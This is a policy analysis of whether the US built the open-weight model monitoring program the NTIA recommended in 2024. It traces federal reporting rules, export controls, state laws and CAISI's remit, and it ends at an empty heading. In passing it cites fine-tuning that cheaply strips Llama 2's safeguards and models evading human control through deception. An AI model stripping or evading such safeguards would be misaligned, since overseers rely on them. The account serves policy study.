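# Whether the United States built the open-weight monitoring program the NTIA recommended in 2024

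## What the NTIA recommended in July 2024

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and everyone else uses it through a website or a programming interface. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department for advice on whether developers should be free to publish the weights of very powerful models.

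The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications and information policy. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on July 30, 2024, recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted for now. It also recommended a standing program to collect evidence about the models, compare that evidence with thresholds, and act if the results called for it. Leaving the models unrestricted required no action, but the program required staff, money, measurements and some agreement about how much danger is too much, so one can check what two administrations did afterwards against that second recommendation.

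### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer produces them by training the model on enormous quantities of text or other data. Training a leading model is expensive (about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to a figure the NTIA cited), but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

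Once a model's weights are public, other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, shrink it, or merge it with other models, all with far less skill and computing power than training from scratch requires. Fine-tuning can also remove safety features. The NTIA cited *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023), which showed that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B cost less than $200 and left its performance intact. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, often by clever prompting ("jailbreaking"), but the developer of a closed model can filter what users send in and watch for abuse. A developer who has published the weights cannot do that for copies running on other people's machines. Running the model on their own machines also lets hospitals and banks use it without sending their data to anyone.

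The developer also cannot take the weights back. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but anyone who already has it can share it by other means. Mistral, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no one party controls it. Takedown requests might work better against very large models, because those tend to run in commercial data centers. Still, the NTIA generally thought that nobody could feasibly reverse a release. A restriction can keep a dangerous capability out of open-weight models only if it comes before the release, and most of the NTIA's recommendations follow from that.

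### What the president asked for

In section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and then report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and on what policy should be. The order had a definition for the term. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, applies across many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

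- helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition.

The NTIA published a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and held two public events. President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

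### Marginal risk, and why the evidence fell short

The agency considered the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. Commenters as different as Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology had urged this approach.

In the NTIA's version, a risk counted only if it passed three tests. It had to be greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for those without. It had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as a search engine, or from AI models too small to meet the definition. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already released, since policy could do little about weights already in circulation. The agency also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

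Few risks passed all three tests on the evidence available in 2024. The NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped with weapons more than information already on the internet, though it cited AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure predictor, as a counterpoint in an endnote. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login credentials, but free attack tools such as Metasploit had existed for years. The NTIA also thought American open-weight models might let foreign rivals skip the cost of training their own and so undercut US controls on chip exports, but it could not say by how much.

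The NTIA's firmest finding was that open models had already increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent, compared with both closed models and older tools. The models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main example, has 860 million parameters, while the order's definition starts in the tens of billions. The best-documented harm from open weights therefore came from models outside the class the president had asked about, and the NTIA used this as an argument against restricting that class.

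All of these findings were limited by timing, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Their results set a baseline but reveal little about what the next release will add. The agency warned that unless research and monitoring changed, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. This was a serious problem for a report that recommended waiting for evidence, and the NTIA proposed the monitoring program to address it.

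### Restrict, monitor or promote

The agency weighed three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights for some classes of model through bans, export controls, licenses or a staged release in which access widens as risks become clearer. It could monitor the field and build the capacity to respond. Or it could accept openness, either by not intervening or by promoting it with subsidies and procurement rules.

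Restricting open weights might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make a biological weapon, and might stop rival states from building on American work. The NTIA weighed these benefits against the harm to research, including safety research that needs direct access to weights, and the chance that investment and talent would move abroad. If other countries with capable developers did not also restrict weights, the risk would persist whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code.

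A hands-off approach would impose the lightest regulatory burden and help small firms and academics. The agency objected that it would leave the government less able to understand the risks as they developed or to prepare measures against them, and that actively promoting open weights might make many of those risks worse.

The NTIA said monitoring would "likely require significant investment" and could burden companies, especially small ones. It also warned that compelled disclosure might expose trade secrets, and that a badly run program could waste public money without reducing risk by much. In return, the government would gain time to hire people and learn while the country kept the benefits of open models.

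The NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions in the future. A ban in 2024 would also have cut off much of the research that could produce better evidence.

This reasoning holds only if somebody monitors for danger, which keeps open the option of restricting future models. Leaving weights unrestricted without monitoring is the third policy, which the agency had considered and rejected. The two policies look much the same from outside until a dangerous capability arrives.

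### The three steps

The first step was to collect evidence. The NTIA wanted the government to standardize methods for testing and auditing foundation models, and to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, or require them "where appropriate and where authority exists". In an endnote, it cited one such authority then in force, the same executive order's requirement that certain developers report safety-test results to the federal government. It expected much from the US AI Safety Institute, a new body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that planned to test leading models before and after deployment. (The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, in June 2025.) The NTIA also wanted outside researchers to have access to some closed models. It asked for criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their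 developers published the weights, and wanted the results made public as far as possible.

The same step also covered research. The government was to do some of it itself, and the Department of Energy, for example, planned to study dual-use models on its supercomputers. The government could also support outside research with grants or computing time. The topics extended beyond weapons and hacking to privacy, law and the effects of AI on how people behave.

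The last part of the first step is the core of the recommended program. The government was to keep a portfolio of risks, unlikely ones included. Each entry was to have three things attached:

- one or more leading indicators, which are measurements that show what open-weight models will soon be able to do before they can do it
- a threshold for each indicator
- a set of possible policy responses

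An indicator could be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to act on the outside world, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. When an indicator met its threshold, the government "should consider intervening", which left officials free to decide against it.

In the second step the government would evaluate the evidence. It would track how far open models trailed closed ones, better define which models deserved attention, and employ social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as technical specialists to judge the results. The NTIA wanted the hiring drive that began under the executive order to continue.

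The third step was to act if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The strictest option was to keep a model from the public altogether. A milder one was to allow public use of a hosted model but forbid the release of its weights. The government could also order distribution platforms not to carry restricted weights. The agency thought such measures would burden the open-weight field heavily and should require significant evidence. It mentioned the Export Administration Act as a possible legal basis and said Congress could supply another, but it did little to examine the question of legal authority.

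Many of the responses the NTIA had in mind did not involve model weights. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, the best remedy may be to control the materials. If it writes convincing fraudulent emails, better email filters may do more than any rule about models. Meanwhile, the government was to support openness, for instance through subsidies and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for researchers.

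### The worked example

A monitoring template in an appendix to the NTIA report applies the whole process to a single risk, which is that foundation models increase the number of people who could make a weapon and so make it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States will make and use one. The template does not cover the separate risk of expert scientists using AI to invent more potent weapons.

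It has two indicators. One is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to none. The other is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated specialist supplier down to a local store. Evaluators would first red-team the most advanced open and closed models, attacking them as a hostile user would. Subject-matter experts would then judge how much the model helped and whether it had found a way to use materials that are easier to buy.

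The two answers identify a cell in the table below, and that cell lists the responses to consider. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
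|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
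| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose testing shows that a model can guide someone with a doctorate to a weapon, using materials from a lightly regulated supplier. The grid lists no action for this case. If a new model a year later can do the same for someone with a master's degree, one column to the left, the responsible agency should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the grid would list no action until a model could guide someone with even less training, another column to the left. The only response listed there is to restrict models, presumably because the government has already used its controls on materials.

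The NTIA offered the template to show how a decision might work and did not propose these particular thresholds. Specialists would supply the real entries, and agencies already monitoring AI risks in their own fields would make the final decisions there. The example still shows that the NTIA expected a program concrete enough for an official to look up a test result and see the available options.

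Both indicators in the grid measure what foundation models make possible, with open and closed models tested side by side. Neither isolates what open weights add or measures how soon a capability found in a closed model will reach an open one. The government would need the measurements in the second step to learn either.

### Closed models as early warning

The NTIA's advice on open-weight models emphasizes auditing closed models because closed models were ahead in 2024. The NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities "within months or years", so testing the best closed models gives a leading indicator of what open models will probably be able to do. Examiners can then gather evidence before open weights are released, rather than only afterward.

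The agency called the interval the "policymaking runway": the time between a capability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. Its length determines how quickly officials have to work. Commenters in early 2024 gave very different figures, and later measurements have replaced them:

- The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half.
- Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year, measured against OpenAI's closed models.
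- Stability AI, which releases open models itself, thought it was shrinking. By its count an open model had once needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2-70B rivaled GPT-3.5 after about eight.
- Meta replied that no general estimate was possible.

The NTIA's study took nine months from the signing of the order to publication, and the agency only had to give advice. If the shorter estimates of the lag between closed and open models are right, a government that began studying a capability when it first appeared in a closed model might finish just as an open model with the same capability came out. This is the main argument for setting indicators, thresholds and responses in advance.

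The method requires information about closed models, which may be hard to get. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, told the NTIA that the best way to estimate the gap might be to ask developers directly, who may be neither willing nor required to answer. The method also requires closed models to remain ahead, because a capability that appears first in an open-weight model leaves no time to prepare. The NTIA partly allowed for this by asking the government to compare rates of progress, so that it would notice when an open model was about to catch up with or pass a closed one.

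### Why size is a poor guide

The program also needed a way to decide which models to monitor. The executive order's definition relied partly on the number of parameters, and the NTIA thought any such numerical measure would go out of date. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after Biden signed the order. With 8 billion parameters, that model is too small to meet the definition, but on a number of benchmarks it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and does meet it.

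The number of computing operations used in training has the same weakness, because better algorithms and designs let a model reach the same performance with fewer operations. The agency accepted such counts as a first filter, but wanted definitions that also covered the training data, the range of tasks a model can do, its measured performance, how many people use it and what kinds of information it handles. A definition based only on size could miss biological models, which can be small. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, and some other biological design tools have only hundreds of millions.

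The NTIA notes in an endnote that if small models keep getting more capable, that is a reason to broaden the definition, so that the rules still cover the dangerous ones. But if training keeps getting cheaper, that may be a reason to narrow it, because nobody can enforce a rule against a very large number of people who can each train such a model. Both trends were under way, and the NTIA did not settle which should count for more.

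### What the advice left open

The NTIA admitted that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks foundation models pose, or to respond to them effectively. Building that capacity was a large part of its recommendation.

The NTIA addressed nearly all of its advice to "the federal government" or "the U.S. government". It named no single lead agency, proposed no budget and set no deadline. In the template, the agency responsible for a given risk makes the decision. This is sensible, since specialists in biological weapons know more about them than a communications agency does. But several parts of the program, such as tracking the gap between open and closed models and maintaining the portfolio as a whole, don't fall under any one risk. Without an assigned agency, a budget or a deadline, a later administration could let these tasks lapse without ever deciding to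 end them.

The public summaries gave even less detail. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the NTIA (2024) described an "ongoing program" that included research, indicators, thresholds and expert staff, but it did not mention audits, compelled or voluntary, or measuring the gap between closed and open models. Press coverage, such as PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024), led with the freedom to publish. In that story, written by the Associated Press, NTIA head Alan Davidson said "We recognize the importance of open systems."

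Taken whole, the advice breaks down into seven components, specific enough for a reader to check each against what the government later did.

1. Audits and disclosure. The government standardizes the testing of foundation models, closed ones included, compels audits where it has the authority, and sets criteria for which models need testing before their weights go public.
2. Research into risks, benefits and safeguards, both by federal agencies and by outside researchers with federal support.
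3. A portfolio of risks, each with at least one leading indicator, a threshold for every indicator and a list of possible responses.
4. Continuing measurement of the gap between closed and open models, which is the length of the policymaking runway.
5. Benchmarks and definitions that pick out the models worth watching by more than parameter counts or computing operations.
6. Expert staff in technical fields, law, social science and policy who can judge the evidence.
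7. Readiness to act once a threshold is crossed, through limits on access to models or by other means, together with active support for openness in the meantime.

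## The duty to report to the federal government, and its repeal

Companies held most of the evidence the NTIA wanted and could mostly decide what to share. The exception was section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the order that had commissioned the NTIA's report. In that section, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to submit reports that included red-team results. The duty lasted about a year, and Commerce is known to have used it for a single survey.

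### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, so it could begin before the model existed. Commerce was to set the technical conditions. Until it did, the order covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

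Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running continuously at full speed, would reach the reporting threshold for models in about twelve days.

Model developers had to give the government information on:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
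- who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

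The duty required disclosure, which is less than the audits the NTIA wanted the government to compel where it could. During that interim period, a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. The list also omitted whether the developer planned to publish the weights, which is the most important question for open-weight models. Security around the weights, which matters a great deal for a closed model, matters for an open-weight model only until its release.

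The threshold was also high. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time, a little over a third of the threshold. The high threshold mattered less because the NTIA wanted to use advanced closed models as early warning, and those were the most likely to cross it first.

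### The Defense Production Act

An agency can compel companies to answer questions only if Congress has given it the power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for the national defense. The Congressional Research Service thought section 4.2 of the order most likely rested on Title VII of the Act. Commerce later cited section 705 of that title, which authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry can supply.

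Critics usually objected that Biden had stretched a wartime law to cover peacetime software. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, treats the argument of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, as representative. The foundation argued that an emergency statute should not be used for purposes unrelated to defense production when there is no emergency. President George H.W. Bush had raised a similar concern when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, complaining that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

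Bullock conceded that the use was new. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments of a single industry (it had assessed artificial intelligence once before, in 1994), not for continuous reporting with no end date. But nothing in the text forbids continuous surveys, and Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security, critical infrastructure, energy and space. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as getting natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock's reading of the statute is the stronger one, but that doesn't settle whether it was wise to build a permanent AI reporting system on a defense-production law. Bullock also thought that a law written for the purpose would be better.

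### The proposed rule of September 2024

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense-related industries, handled the work. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11 it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would make the reporting regular.

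Each quarter, a company was to email BIS if it planned within the next six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large enough computing cluster. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

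BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. In return, the government would have learned of the largest training runs up to six months before they began. The NTIA's policymaking runway starts only when a capability appears in a closed model, so this notice would have given policymakers more time.

The rule fitted the NTIA's program less well in other respects. Information collected under section 705 is confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense, whereas the NTIA had wanted results made public as far as possible. BIS also left biological models to a separate survey. The rule would have covered only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and people located in the country, so a Chinese company training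 an open-weight model in China would not have had to report to BIS. Elsewhere in the order, Biden had told Commerce to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks, but that requirement would have applied to a foreign developer only if it rented American computers.

According to Bullock, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which would both have to report, objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and careful handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

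BIS never adopted the proposed rule, which would have added a section 702.7 to Title 15 of the federal regulations. In the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but it uses a copy of the text collected in November 2024. The proposal seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, which gave the Biden administration 101 days to finish the rule before leaving office.

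### A memorandum and a draft guide

The administration's other work in those months relied mostly on cooperation. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), to carry out a separate instruction in section 4.8 of the executive order. The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for testing private companies' models. It directed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, but gave it no power to demand a model from anyone.

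NIST had also published voluntary draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024, and it issued a second draft in January 2025. In the second draft, NIST took up the idea of marginal risk and paid more attention to developers of open models.

### An export control that exempted published weights

In its last week, the Biden administration imposed a binding rule on model weights. BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* as an interim final rule, effective January 13, 2025. It dealt largely with advanced chips, but it also created a new export control category for the weights of the most capable AI models.

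The control did not apply to open-weight models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limits it to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", and *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that weights freely available to the public were outside it. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

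The best open-weight model therefore set the threshold for the control. If a closed model needed a license in January and another company published the weights of a better model in June, the closed model would no longer need a license. This is consistent with the NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a stronger one. To apply the threshold, someone had to keep comparing open and closed models, which was one of the tasks the NTIA had not assigned to anyone.

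A license exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to most of the world, but not to countries under an American arms embargo. A developer could therefore need a license to send its weights to one customer in an embargoed country, but under the exemption for open weights, it could post the same weights online for anyone, including that customer, without a license.

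Companies were to begin complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the new leadership at Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. An announcement cannot repeal a regulation, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also held that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

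BIS seems to have formally repealed its 2025 rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a new rule, in force from November 19, that restores earlier license requirements for chips and adds controls on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that BIS formally rescinded the 2025 rule. If the repeal covers the whole rule, as the newsletter implies, it also ended the control on closed weights. None of these dates changed anything for published weights, which the federal government had never controlled.

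### What ended on January 20, 2025

The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his new term. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* locates the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders and actions. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which replaced Executive Order 14110 as the statement of federal AI policy. The new order directed officials to review agency actions taken under the old one and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an AI action plan within 180 days, but not for any reporting by developers.

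The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to require reports, and so ended the continuing duty on model developers and cluster owners. The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations no longer triggered any federal report. BIS had not adopted section 702.7, so no regulation kept the duty in force.

The export rule suggests what a final reporting rule might have achieved. BIS issued it under its export control powers, so it did not depend on Biden's AI order, and it remained on the books for about 22 months under an administration that wanted it gone. But for most of that time nobody enforced it. The administration would probably have refused to enforce a final reporting rule too, but it would have had to announce that refusal, and Congress could have challenged it. Because the reporting rule was still only a proposal, the administration did not have to announce anything.

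The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) outlasted the order, as did the practice of testing models by agreement with their developers. The NTIA's report, which never had legal force, stayed public. BIS kept its general power to survey industry, and in July 2026 part 702 still required compliance with its surveys and set penalties for noncompliance. As long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, the department could in principle send AI developers another mandatory survey, as it did in January 2024, without writing a new rule.

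Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the new order's review of advanced models is voluntary.

### Disclosure laws in the states

Since January 2026 the legal duty to disclose has come from state legislatures. California's SB 53, the first of these laws to take effect, uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Every developer above that threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks they have found in using their models internally.

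SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deploying a model covers publishing the weights, because it includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The law has no exemption for foreign developers either, but many of them may escape it in practice. Some train strong models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and others earn too little for the heavier duties. A foreign company that meets both thresholds may still have no office or assets in California for the attorney general to pursue, even though anyone in the state can download its weights.

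New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The revenue test has the same weakness as California's, because a small company or a research group can publish weights as permanently as a large one. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits, and no federal law had required them earlier.

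Federal officials can read the published frameworks and model reports, but the confidential material is harder to get. California's SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require them to, and no state can require a federal agency to evaluate what it receives. The law also does not replace the quarterly notice of planned training runs that BIS had proposed. The closest equivalent to the old confidential reporting is the risk summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

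## The AI Action Plan and the new tasks of the NTIA and CAISI

In 2025 the Trump administration gave new work to the NTIA and to the US AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had counted on to test leading models. The institute became CAISI in June and continued testing models, but for fewer risks and with more attention to foreign systems. In July the White House asked the NTIA to help small businesses adopt open-weight models. The administration did not assign anyone to decide how dangerous an open-weight model would have to be before the government stepped in.

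### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In a June 2024 presentation, *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, its director, Elizabeth Kelly (2024), described plans for a new government capability to test frontier models (the most advanced of the day) directly. The tests would begin with abilities that could threaten national security, and the institute would share feedback with the developers.

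The institute's remit covered public safety and individual rights as well as national security, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce also wanted the institute to address the lack of standard measurements for frontier AI, and the NTIA's program could hardly have worked without them.

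Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks, several of which continue the institute's earlier work.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Main contact for testing private companies' models, under Biden's October 2024 memorandum | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research |
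| Risks | National security first, with public safety and individual rights also in the remit | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Access to models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Foreign systems | Not among the priorities in Kelly's presentation | Capabilities of adversaries' systems, how widely people use them, and any backdoors or covert foreign influence |
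| Work abroad | Better global coordination on AI safety | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

The testing changed less than the language used to describe it. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence of the statement, he said CAISI would make sure that commercial systems met national security standards. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, carried a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name."

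The statement doesn't define "demonstrable", and the word's meaning could matter a good deal for the NTIA's program. If it covers any risk that an evaluator can show in a test, it is close to what the NTIA wanted from red-teaming. If it covers only harms that have already occurred, it would rule out most of the NTIA's portfolio, because the NTIA wanted to include unlikely risks and catch them early.

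CAISI was also to lead only unclassified evaluations, which left any classified ones to the security agencies.

### The plan's case for open models

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump called for it in Executive Order 14179. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and is responsible for overseeing the plan's implementation, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies, with more than 90 policy goals, and puts no duties on developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text.

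One section is called "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". (Open-source usually means that the developer publishes more than the weights, such as the code.) Most of the section's argument also appears in the NTIA's report. Startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights, and sometimes its training data, to run rigorous experiments.

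The White House also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It said the United States therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values."

In 2024 the NTIA was concerned that foreign rivals might build on American weights and avoid the cost of training their own models. A year later the White House was more interested in whose weights the rest of the world would build on. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) credits DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, with raising the stakes of the debate. Both concerns can be right, since rivals can also download a model that becomes a worldwide standard, but the Action Plan's section on open models mentions only the benefit of setting that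 standard.

The White House also said who should decide about releases. Whether to publish a model's weights is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's part is to create "a supportive environment for open models". It recommended five actions:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, the shared pool that the NTIA had also supported
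- prepare that resource, then a pilot, for permanent operation
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development
- have the NTIA "convene stakeholders to help drive adoption" of open models by small and medium-sized businesses

Four of the five actions concern resources and research, and the fifth has the NTIA hold meetings to increase the use of open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, notes in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* that the same agency ran the public comment period on open weights under Biden. In 2024 the NTIA used that process to collect evidence on whether the government should restrict these models.

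The list leaves out government purchasing, which the NTIA had mentioned in 2024 as a way to promote open models. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the White House did not encourage federal agencies to use open models. The president of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had suggested in 2023 that procurement rules could give open-source technology the market it was struggling to find.

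### What the plan asked CAISI to do

CAISI's most important assignment, near the end of the plan, was to work with developers to test frontier systems for national security risks, and to bring in other agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The list in Lutnick's statement was shorter and did not include nuclear or radiological weapons.

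Under a second assignment, CAISI and the national security agencies were to check adversaries' models used in the United States, especially in critical infrastructure, for backdoors, other malicious behavior and covert foreign influence. They were also to compare American and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign ones.

The test for political alignment appears much earlier in the plan, in a section on free speech. The White House asked CAISI to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". These are the only CAISI evaluations the plan suggests publishing. The NTIA had wanted safety-test results made public as far as possible, but the section on national security tests contains no such request.

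The political test also has little to do with marginal risk. A model that repeats party slogans will do so whether people download it or use it through a website. A poor result is a reason for a business or agency to choose a different model, but it barely helps the government judge whether publishing the weights was dangerous.

Other tasks were closer to the research and expertise parts of the NTIA's program. CAISI was to help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, publish guidance for agencies running their own evaluations, and bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It was also to join a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Department's research agency. The White House wanted CAISI and several other agencies to prioritize recruiting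 leading AI researchers.

Writing for the Institute for Law & AI on the day the plan came out, Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed much of this in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* and put the national security tests first. He warned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed.

### No threshold for open weights

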